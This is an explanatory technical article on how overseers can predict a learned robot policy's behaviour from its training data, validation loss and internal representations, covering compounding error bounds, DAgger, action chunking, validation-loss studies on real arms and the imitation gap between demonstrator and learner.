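# Predicting a learned robot policy's behaviour from its training data and representations

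## What is being predicted, and from what evidence

A learned robot policy is a neural network that takes in what a robot observes, such as camera images and joint positions, and outputs the actions the robot should take. Engineers train it instead of writing its rules by hand, often by having it copy recordings of the task. The resulting behaviour is encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights, so nobody can simply read what the policy will do. An overseer, meaning the person or team who decides whether and where the policy may run, must therefore predict how it will behave. The usual method is to run the robot and count successes. Researchers have also tried to predict behaviour before the robot moves, using the policy's training data and the activity inside the network when it processes an observation.

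### Policies, demonstrations and copying

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions that the policy is trained to copy. The demonstrator is often a person steering the robot by remote control, but it can also be a program. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained grasping policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations from motion-planning software.

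Behaviour cloning is supervised training on such recordings. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, defines the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as an average over the recorded pairs of observation and action. For $N$ pairs it comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the observation and action in the $i$-th pair, $\theta$ are the network's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability (or probability density, for continuous actions) that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. A recorded action with probability 0.9 contributes a term of about 0.1 to the average, while one with probability 0.1 contributes about 2.3.

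Prediction is difficult in large part because of what this formula leaves out. The average covers only observations in the recordings, but the policy's own actions may lead it to others. The formula also has no term for the task or the demonstrator's reasons, so a policy that makes the right movement because of an irrelevant cue can have the same loss as one that uses the relevant cue.

Reinforcement learning instead lets the policy act, scores the outcome with a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward $J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi_\theta)}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is one run and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that behaviour cloning does not maximise this quantity directly. A cloned policy's performance therefore depends closely on the quality and mix of its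 demonstrations.

A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish. The policy's actions affect what it observes next, so small copying errors can grow during a run. Many current policies produce a chunk of several future actions at once, carry out the first few, then take a new observation and produce another chunk.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise when the policy is used. A new kitchen or a higher table can cause it. The robot can also cause it, for example by knocking over a cup when every cup in the training data stood upright.

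Many of the largest policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines a VLA as a system that must take images and a natural-language instruction as input and that directly generates control commands. This excludes language models that only choose among ready-made skills. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ combines camera images, the instruction and the robot's own joint readings, and $A_t$ is a chunk of $H$ future actions. Developers start from a model already trained on web images and text, then train it further on robot data. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and $\pi_0$ learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Anyone overseeing a VLA therefore has to account for a large amount of training data, only part of which is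 demonstrations.

### Representations, and two ways of using them

When a policy processes an observation, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. The activations that encode an observation are its representation, and a representation treated as a single vector is an embedding. In one policy that Majumdar and colleagues tested, an embedding of 512 numbers encodes the camera images, the arm's joint readings and a point the operator marked on the object to grasp.

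Broadly, researchers either read representations with a probe or change them. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes how to probe a VLA. Researchers feed recorded observations through the network, store the activation vector $z$ at a chosen layer for each observation, and fit a linear function from those vectors to a target quantity. For an arm that moves cups, the target might be the distance from gripper to cup. The probe would then be $\hat{y} = w^\top z + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted on some recordings and checked on others.

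The choice of a linear function rests on the linear representation hypothesis, an idea from language model research which holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the hypothesis to robots and shows mathematically that, given an ideal representation, a linear probe could read off the value of a physical quantity after a candidate sequence of actions, such as the cup's final position. Measurements are needed to determine whether a trained policy's representation is close to this ideal. A successful probe also does not show that the policy uses the information the probe finds. The activations may encode the distance to the cup, for example, without that distance affecting the choice of action.

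Activation editing addresses this gap by changing the activations while the policy runs and testing whether the behaviour changes too. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes edits meant to push a VLA's activations towards those of successful runs. On average, the edited activations did move towards the centre of the unedited successes and away from the centre of the failures. Edited runs that succeeded stayed close to the average successful path throughout, while those that failed kept only part of the shift or fell back to the path typical of failure. The paper takes this as a sign that these regions of activation space are linked to how the task goes. That interpretation needs some care, because a robot that has already dropped its cup has a different camera view, which would change its activations on its own. A change in the success rate when the edit is switched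 on and everything else stays the same is stronger evidence from any such experiment.

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders do not require someone to name the quantity of interest beforehand. These networks represent activations using a few active features out of many.

### Three questions about an arm that moves cups

Suppose a robot arm has learned to move the red cup from a counter to a shelf, and in every training demonstration the red cup was also the one nearest the arm. The arm's overseer may want to know how often it will succeed in a given setting, which rule or goal it follows, and what it will do in the next few seconds.

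A robot arm's success rate means little unless the test conditions are specified. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) deliberately made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, and notes that a wider range of starting positions would change the figures. A success rate can also hide very different kinds of failure. One of the team's policies succeeded at turning a cup upside down in 33.5% of 200 simulated runs, but in 89 of the 200 runs the arm never left its starting pose. When it did move, it succeeded about 60% of the time. The freezing did not occur when the team deliberately changed the test conditions, although one would expect a policy to do worse under those changes.

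"Move the red cup" and "move the nearest cup" fit every recording of the imagined arm equally well, so the recordings cannot show which rule governs it. An overseer who means to let people put cups down anywhere needs to know, and tests in which the red cup is also the nearest cannot distinguish the two. The same doubt arises about real VLAs. Kadam and Parsa review two test suites that alter the scenes of LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which developers most often report results. In one suite, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, which both score above 90% on the standard scenes, fell to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. A later model, $\pi_{0.5}$, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. Tests with the other suite showed that many models largely ignore the instruction. If a model acts the same way whatever the instruction, then the instruction is not part of its rule,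 however well it scores. The fall to 0% is harder to interpret, because the policy might be reaching for remembered places, or it might locate the object correctly but be unable to adapt its movement.

Predictions about the next few seconds concern a single run, such as whether the gripper is about to close on the handle or sweep the neighbouring glass off the counter. A policy that produces action chunks has already computed its next commands, so those don't need to be predicted, but the overseer mostly cares about their consequences. A correct prediction is useful only if it arrives while someone can still stop the arm. Agia frames failure detection as deciding at each moment, from everything the policy has observed and done so far, whether the run will end in failure if it continues.

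Knowing one of these things is not enough to know the others. For example, an arm may follow the right rule and still drop one cup in four. Quartey notes that a high success rate does not establish that the robot respected every requirement in a particular run. The arm might put the cup on the shelf every time but sometimes pass it over an open laptop.

### Where the evidence comes from

An overseer can examine the training data before the policy runs. The data show which situations the demonstrations cover, how densely, and which cues always occurred together, so an overseer who looked for the coincidence of "red" and "nearest" would find it. But the data don't show what the network learned from them. In trials by Majumdar and colleagues, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut a policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made almost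 no difference. The demonstrations had varied the positions of objects on the table, so an overseer might have predicted that the person would cause more trouble than the table height. Training data can also include more than demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a training recipe that combines demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and with expert interventions during them, and an overseer would need the record of all three.

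Activations depend on the trained network itself, so they are evidence about what training produced. Collecting them requires observations to feed in and access to the network's internals, which a company that only rents a model may not have. The robot does not need to move, because the observations can be recorded images, including ones altered to show a condition the robot has not met. However, activations can reflect only what reaches the sensors. A full cup and an empty one may look identical to the camera, and Majumdar and colleagues say their image-based forecasts cannot detect hidden changes of this kind, such as a different mass.

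The most direct evidence is behaviour, observed by running the policy on a real robot or in simulation. Simulated results vary in how well they carry over to real robots. Kadam and Parsa report a strong correlation with real results for SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups. At the time of their survey, simulators that generate video of the robot's future had not been checked against real-robot results. Even in a careful simulation, a small detail can make the results misleading. The TRI LBM Team found that all its policies turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. When the team cut the real runs off at the simulator's time limit, the real success rate dropped to a similar level, so the time limit probably explained the gap. The team could not explain a gap in the same direction on a task with a kiwi fruit.

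### Why testing is not enough

Even if behaviour is the most direct evidence, an overseer may look elsewhere, partly because testing real robots takes so much time and labour. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that few robots can run in parallel, a person often has to record each outcome, and someone has to reset the scene carefully between attempts. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives 10 to 60 trials as the usual limit for robot manipulation. For a policy that truly succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way after 20 runs, 14 after 50 and 10 after 100. The TRI LBM Team carried out 1,800 real trials, an unusually large number, but this gave only 50 runs for each combination of task, policy and condition. Some papers don't report how many trials they ran. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*,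 Abuelsamen (2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers on multi-fingered hands stated the number of trials behind a reported rate.

Some failures must not happen even once, such as a robot arm scalding a child while carrying hot drinks. Testers cannot let such accidents happen in order to count them, and accident-free runs are only weak evidence of safety. Fifty runs without an accident are still compatible, at the 95% level, with an accident rate of nearly 6%, and showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 accident-free runs. Agia describes failures in deployment as costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible, and adds that designers may be unable to anticipate some of them.

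Tests also cannot cover every setting. Majumdar and colleagues needed more than 500 hardware trials to test two policies under twelve changes, made one at a time. The changes were three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person nearby and a different table height. A working kitchen varies in far more ways than these, but even these twelve changes can be combined into 1,024 settings, and testing a single policy 20 times in each would take more than 20,000 runs.

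Training data and activations can reduce this burden, but several of the methods described later still need some rollouts for calibration. Majumdar and colleagues measure each policy's success rate over 30 trials under normal conditions, then use it to set the threshold at which an observation counts as abnormal. Agia traces successes and failures back to individual demonstrations, which requires completed runs with known outcomes. Agia's failure monitor requires successful runs. For methods like these, "without watching it act" means without watching the policy in the new setting, after a modest number of runs in a familiar one.

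## How small copying errors grow over a run

The easiest forecast an overseer can make from training data uses the copying error itself. Engineers usually keep some demonstrations out of training and compute the policy's loss on them, called the validation loss, without running the robot. But this loss, like the training loss, doesn't cover the situations that the policy's own errors lead to. Those situations can cause further errors, a process researchers call compounding error. For example, if the arm reaches a centimetre too far left, the cup may appear at an angle that no demonstration contains. The policy may then respond less accurately and move the arm to a position even less like those in the demonstrations.

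### Growth with the square of the run's length

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much harm such errors can do, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. It applies to a run of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and a demonstrator who always responds to the same situation in the same way. The policy slips when it picks a different action from the demonstrator's. The chance of a slip at step $t$, in the situations the demonstrator reaches, is $\epsilon_t$, and the average of these chances over the run is $\epsilon$. Held-out demonstrations provide an estimate of $\epsilon$.

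Until its first slip, the policy does what the demonstrator would have done and so meets the same situations. The chance that the first slip comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. The demonstrations put no limit on what happens afterwards, so the derivation assumes the worst, an extra cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, or $T-t+1$ in all. Writing $C(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total cost and $C(\pi^*)$ for the demonstrator's, and adding up over every step at which the first slip could come, we get

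$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon$$

Suppose a policy slips with probability 0.001 per step, a run lasts 200 steps, and the policy never recovers from a slip. The chance that it has slipped by step $t$ is $1-0.999^t$, and summing this over the 200 steps gives an average of about 19 steps gone wrong per run. If the policy instead corrects each slip at once, the average is 0.2. Both policies have the same error on the demonstrations. The average of 19 describes individual runs poorly, since about 82% of runs contain no slip and the other 18% lose around 100 steps each. For the policy that never recovers, doubling the run to 400 steps raises the average to about 71.

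The bound comes to 40 mistakes for the 200-step run, because its last inequality counts every slip as if it caused a mistake at every step. Mistakes can still grow quadratically with the length of the run. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction task where this happens, in which each output depends on the one before. The formula for that task gives about 18 mistakes at the same slip rate and length.

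### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Training starts from ordinary demonstrations. The learned policy then runs, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. A new policy trains on these labelled situations together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the demonstrator can choose some of the actions, because a barely trained policy would otherwise visit many situations that a better one never reaches.

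DAgger changes the bound because $\epsilon$ now refers to situations the learner reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

We can derive this by moving the point where the learner hands control to the demonstrator from after step $T$ back to the start, one step at a time. Each move replaces one of the learner's actions with the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator acts at every later step in both cases. The replacement changes the cost only if the learner would have slipped at that step, and then by at most $u$. The slip probabilities over the $T$ steps add up to $T\epsilon$.

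If the arm nudges a cup and the demonstrator could recover in 3 extra steps, then $u$ is 3 and the expected extra cost in the 200-step example is at most 0.6. If the arm knocks the cup off the counter, $u$ may be as large as the rest of the run, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies it trains meets the bound up to a constant, where $\epsilon$ is now the error of the best single policy on the pooled data. An error figure from DAgger's later rounds is therefore more useful to an overseer than the same figure from demonstrations alone, but obtaining it requires letting an imperfect policy run.

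### When the length of the run stops mattering

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty under certain assumptions. Theorists had long considered the penalty unavoidable for this method. The proof analyses the logarithmic loss defined in the previous section and compares whole runs instead of single steps.

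Let $q$ be the chance that the policy and a deterministic demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is driving, because both meet the same situations until they first disagree. Moving from the demonstrator's situations to the learner's therefore costs nothing. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the policy loses at most $Rq$. The logarithmic loss, summed over one recording, measures how probable the policy makes that whole sequence of actions, so minimising it keeps $q$ small. For $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

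$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is expected total reward and $\hat\pi$ the learned policy. The length of the run does not appear.

A fixed slip rate still does more harm in a longer run. But longer demonstrations also give the policy more steps to learn from, and under these assumptions its slip rate falls fast enough to offset the added harm.

The assumptions are demanding:

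- The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own. If even the best candidate keeps a small error rate per step, the run length can re-enter the bound as a multiplier of that rate.
- The same network must serve every step. Learning a separate rule for each step brings the length back.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R$ grows with the run and the bound grows in proportion.
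- The demonstrator must be deterministic. With a demonstrator who varies at random, the error shrinks only with the square root of $n$, and when every step carries reward the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

Under the same assumptions, no method that queries the demonstrator during training, including DAgger, can outperform cloning on every task. However, Foster and colleagues construct tasks where querying helps a great deal, such as one where the demonstrator's first action is hard to copy but any mistake in it is easy to correct.

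In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, lengthening the run from 50 to 500 steps did not widen the gap between the learner and the demonstrator. Both were neural networks with the same architecture, so the first assumption held by design. That assumption may not hold when a person steers a robot arm, especially if the person can see something the policy's cameras cannot.

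### Continuous actions

Joint commands are real numbers, so a policy that is off by a thousandth of a degree has, strictly speaking, chosen a different action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, given enough data, a learner's average error can be made arbitrarily small while it still almost never matches the demonstrator exactly. The slip rate is then 1, and the bounds above become useless. What matters instead is how large the errors are and whether the physical system shrinks or enlarges them.

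A system is exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor per step. Suppose two runs start a distance $d$ apart and their commands differ by at most $\eta$ at each step. In a stable system, their distance after $t$ steps is at most $K\rho^t d + K\eta/(1-\rho)$, where $K$ is a constant and $\rho$ is below 1. With $K=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, command differences of up to 1 millimetre add at most 1 centimetre to the distance between the runs, however long they last.

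Cloning can fail even in a stable system, because a learned policy reacts to its own deviations and its command errors may therefore grow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for what they call simple policies, which have no memory, choose an average action that varies smoothly with the present state, and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. A plain network that outputs one action at a time is an example. They construct a family of tasks that are stable both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control. A learner can reach a low error on the demonstrations, but for any method that produces simple policies, there is a task in the family on which the error in use is larger by a factor of order $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over 200 steps that factor is about 17,000.

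The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations because the demonstrator never strays in one particular direction. Let $a$ be the strength of the learner's response to a deviation in that direction. With one choice of constants, each step multiplies the deviation by $1.2+a$ in the first system and by $a-0.95$ in the second. Deviations shrink in the first only if $a$ is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if $a$ is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of $a$ works for both, and the demonstrations give no way to tell which system the learner is controlling. Sending no commands would be safe in either system, but the actions the learner has correctly copied cancel a coupling that would otherwise keep one of them stable.

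Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on this construction. As training went on, the validation loss fell but the policies performed worse when run, and random commands did better than every learned policy.

The result is worse for systems that are unstable when left alone. In some of these tasks, any method that learns only from demonstrations can produce a policy whose error doubles at each step, up to a ceiling, even if the policy has memory and randomness of any kind. Ten doublings increase an error of 0.001 to about 1. These theorems all describe worst cases, so they rule out a general guarantee from low loss but don't establish how often real arm tasks behave this way.

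### What action chunks and disturbed demonstrations repair

A policy that doesn't meet the definition of "simple" can avoid the exponential error growth in the stable construction. For example, a policy with memory can use the effect of its last command to identify which system it is in. In the same experiments, diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than plain cloning. Action chunking, which here meant carrying out 4 or 8 actions per observation, improved results further, and the error no longer grew exponentially.

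In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially whenever the system is stable by itself. During a chunk, the commands do not respond to the current deviation, so the policy cannot amplify it while the system shrinks it. With the constants used above, 43% of a deviation remains after 8 steps and 19% after 16.

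Many robot arms plausibly meet this condition, because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. But the controller stabilises only the arm. If the arm pushes a cup towards the edge of the counter, the cup stays there, and a policy halfway through a chunk will not react to it.

If the system is unstable by itself, changing the policy is not enough and the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions in some recordings, so the data include the demonstrator's responses to situations slightly off the usual path. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially as long as the demonstrator's control is stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, cloning with enough noise matched more elaborate methods that collect data in repeated rounds. This weakens the case for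 DAgger's repeated labelling, at least where random disturbances are safe to apply.

### Validation loss and success on real robots

How well validation loss tracks performance depends partly on the loss function. In one training run of Foster and colleagues' walking figure, the logarithmic loss on held-out data tracked reward closely. With squared error, policies with nearly the same validation loss earned noticeably different rewards.

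In the robomimic study, the saved version of a policy with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best version. Cowling (2026) recounts this finding in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, which contains the most detailed measurements on real robots. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He compared 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and in 930 real rollouts. His main measure was action error, the average difference between the commands a policy outputs and the demonstrator's.

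The correlations below are on a scale from −1 to +1, where −1 would mean that a lower action error always goes with a higher success rate. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on recordings with the idle moments before the demonstrator's first movement cut out.

| Policy | Action error and success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among policies with equally many demonstrations | Rollouts in which the arm never started |
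|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start kept | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

Within each kind of policy, the number of demonstrations predicts success as well as action error does, and action error appears to add nothing once that number is accounted for. Between kinds of policy, lower action error went with lower success. Diffusion Policy with the idle start kept had the lowest action error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. This reversal arose partly because the policies were scored over chunks of different lengths, and errors are larger for actions predicted further ahead.

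SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ can be compared more fairly because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. Counting only rollouts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA stayed in its rest pose, much like the frozen arm in the TRI LBM Team's cup-turning task.

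A policy trained on demonstrations that begin with idle frames can learn to stay still and never start the task. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually, and a policy that stays still makes almost no error on the idle frames. When the policy controls the robot, staying still produces the same observation, so the policy stays still again. Removing the idle frames from the start of the demonstrations raised the success of matched Diffusion Policies from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Neither set of validation figures predicted this improvement. Once SmolVLA's arm started moving, action error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81.

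During training, Diffusion Policy's validation loss rose to roughly three to five times its early value, while its action error held steady or fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration, not how good the action it finally outputs is. Someone who watched only the loss might therefore have stopped training too early.

Cowling's study covers one task on one arm, and the room was darker during the rollouts than during the demonstrations, so the lighting may have caused some failures. About 11 rollouts per trained policy may also be too few to detect modest differences between policies trained on the same data. The freezing is harder to dismiss, because four SmolVLA policies that differed only in their random seed started 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, while their action errors differed by about 1%.

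### What an overseer can infer from a loss figure

High error on held-out demonstrations is a good reason to distrust a policy, but low error gives a firm guarantee only when actions are discrete, the demonstrator is deterministic, and the policy will start from the same range of conditions as the recordings. The chance of a mistake anywhere in the run is then at most $T\epsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step, regardless of what a mistake leads to. With an error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps, the policy's success rate cannot be more than 20 percentage points below the demonstrator's. Narrowing that margin to 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 300 held-out demonstrations with no disagreements. Testing the policy directly to the same standard would take about as many runs, but the policy would control the robot instead of the demonstrator.

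With continuous commands, an overseer also needs to know whether the physical system shrinks or amplifies small errors, how much one mistake worsens the outcome if someone corrects it at once, how often the policy takes a new observation, and whether the demonstrations include recoveries. The overseer can study the system's response without the learned policy by replaying recorded commands from a slightly shifted start and measuring whether the gap to the original run closes. For the arm that moves cups, a shifted gripper would probably converge on the recorded path, but a shifted cup would stay where it was and the gripper would miss it. Replaying commands doesn't show whether the policy would adjust to the shifted cup. Held-out demonstrations in which the cup starts out of place, or moves partway through, would test that better than more recordings of the usual kind.

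## When the demonstrator and the learner differ

The guarantees for behaviour cloning assume that the learner could, in principle, act exactly as the demonstrator did, but often it can't. A person steering a robot arm by remote control may be able to look down into a cup that the arm's cameras see only from the side. A person in a video may clear a table with a five-fingered hand, while the robot must do it with a two-fingered gripper. Recordings of people's movements also show only partly how they chose those movements. In each case, the demonstrations lack information an overseer would need to predict the robot's behaviour, and collecting more of them in the same way doesn't provide it.

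### A demonstrator who sees more

The imitation gap is the loss in performance when the demonstrator used information the learner lacks. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game called Poisoned Doors. The first door opens only with a secret code, which is the same in every run, and gives a reward of 1. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each run, gives a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a penalty of 2. The demonstrator knows which door gives the reward of 2 and opens it. The learner doesn't know, and across the recordings the demonstrator opens each unlocked door equally often, so the learner learns to open one of them at random.

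With six doors, five are unlocked, and the learner's expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot 2 + \frac{4}{5}\cdot(-2) = -1.2$$

The demonstrator earns 2 in every run. Anyone who doesn't know which door gives 2 can do no better than enter the code, which always earns 1. But the demonstrator never enters the code, so the learner could discover that option only by trial and error. For $N$ doors the learner's expected reward is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which approaches −2 as $N$ grows.

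Weihs and colleagues prove that perfect training produces exactly this averaging. Many true situations can look the same to the learner. Let $\bar p(a \mid o)$ be the demonstrator's probability of taking action $a$, averaged over all the situations that give the learner observation $o$. The expected logarithmic loss at $o$ is then

$$-\sum_a \bar p(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

and it is smallest when $\pi(a \mid o) = \bar p(a \mid o)$. For six doors, the best possible loss is $\log 5$, or about 1.61, and the learner reaches it by giving each unlocked door a probability of one fifth. A policy that always entered the code would have an infinite loss, because it would give the recorded actions a probability of zero. Training therefore leads away from the policy that earns 1 and towards the one that loses 1.2.

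The effect of averaging depends on how the policy represents its actions. Suppose an operator carries full cups at 10 centimetres per second and empty ones at 40, both kinds are equally common, and the arm's cameras cannot see inside. A network that outputs one speed and trains on squared error will carry every cup at 25 centimetres per second, a speed no demonstration contains. A network that learns a distribution over speeds will carry half of the full cups at 40.

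An overseer can't tell from a loss of 1.61 whether the learner will choose badly. A demonstrator who picked at random among five equally good doors would produce the same loss, and copying that demonstrator would do no harm. Comparing how often the learner and the demonstrator open each door wouldn't help either, since the frequencies match even though the learner's choices don't depend on the hidden facts that made the demonstrator's choices good.

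An overseer needs a record of what the demonstrator saw to tell the two cases apart. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for having no imitation gap, which is that the demonstrator's other information makes no difference to the demonstrator's action once we know the learner's observation. We can test this by training two models to predict the demonstrator's action, one from the learner's observations alone and one from both sets of observations. If the second model does better on held-out recordings, the demonstrator relied on something the learner cannot see. In the six-door game, adding the demonstrator's observations would lower the loss from 1.61 to 0, but for the demonstrator who picks at random the loss would stay at 1.61.

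With human demonstrators, this record is usually incomplete. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, give the example of people showing a robot how to pick fruit. A person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe, feels that it is too hard and leaves it on the branch. A robot without a sense of touch would need to turn any fruit it was unsure about and look at every side. The demonstrators don't do this, so it never appears in the data.

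### What more labels and memory can do

Querying the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does, changes which situations get labels but not what the learner can observe in them. In Poisoned Doors, the demonstrator chooses the door that pays 2 whenever it is queried. The new labels contradict one another just as the old ones did, and none of them contains the code.

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, prove a bound that separates this problem from compounding error. For a run of $T$ steps and a demonstrator $\pi^E$ who sees the full situation, $N$ rounds of DAgger-style training produce at least one policy $\pi$ with

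$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H\,(\epsilon_E + \gamma_N)$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward and $H$ reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake. Further rounds reduce $\gamma_N$, the learning error left after $N$ rounds, but do not change $\epsilon_E$, which measures how far the demonstrator's choices are from those of the best policy that has only the learner's observations.

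Choudhury and Sodhi tested this trade-off with language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A stronger model corrected the agent's attempts using information hidden from the agent, including where the objects were. The agent's success rate was 73.1% when the corrections made little use of this information, 91% when they made moderate use of it, and 5.22% when they made excessive use of it. An agent that learns to go straight to the right drawer doesn't learn how to search, even though it has no way of knowing which drawer is right.

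Memory helps if the learner observed the missing information earlier in the run. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target, a task in which the arm often blocks the camera's view. The demonstrator was a policy that always had every object's position. The learner saw the complete scene only at the start. After that it had partial views, a memory of earlier views, and a simulated forecast of how the demonstrator would have acted from that starting scene.

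The learner succeeded in 90.7% of 511 simulated test scenes, compared with 96.7% for the demonstrator and 43.4% for replaying the forecast. With the same number of labels, a learner trained with DAgger on situations it had reached itself succeeded in 87.8% of scenes, compared with 66.7% for one trained only on the demonstrator's situations. Compounding error is again a large part of the problem once the learner can reconstruct most of what it cannot see.

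Sometimes a learner must search for something the demonstrator already knows, so the demonstrations never show it how to search. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with the goal at one end. The demonstrator knows which end and walks there. A learner that remembers its path but sees only one cell ahead learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the corridor extends ten cells either way from the start, this learner needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking in one direction, and turning back if the goal isn't there, takes 19 on average. The random walk eventually reaches the goal, so an overseer who looked only at the final success rate might miss the fault.

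### Supplying the missing search

If the demonstrations contain no searching, the learner needs another source to learn it from, and Weihs and colleagues use reward. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a second imitator alongside the learner and checks how well that imitator reproduces the demonstrator's action in each situation. The learner copies the demonstrator where the second imitator does this confidently, and relies more on reinforcement learning elsewhere. This requires a reward that scores the learner's own attempts, which engineers using demonstrations often don't have.

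Vuorio and colleagues developed a Bayesian method that needs no such reward signal. They illustrate it with a game in which one of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening at the doors gives a reward of −1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The demonstrator already knows where it is and never listens. If we ignore a small discount for delay, a learner that copies the demonstrator's choice of doors averages $(10-100)/2 = -45$, while one that listens first earns 9.

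The method has three stages:

- It infers from the demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, in the form of a probability distribution over possible rewards. The calculation allows for the demonstrator's knowledge of the hidden facts, so it doesn't mistake informed choices for random ones.
- Engineers list the situations in which exploring is acceptable and assign them a value, expressed as a fraction $k$ of the highest reward.
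- The learner practises in a simulator with the combined rewards. Its policy takes account of everything it has observed so far in the run, so it can weigh the value of finding out more against the value of acting now.

In the tiger game, the learner listened more and found the gold more often as $k$ rose towards 1, but with $k$ equal to 1 it never stopped listening. With low values of $k$ it took more risks. In a larger maze with image observations, a suitable $k$ made the learner behave much like one trained on a hand-written reward. Without the second stage, the learner started by choosing a door at random.

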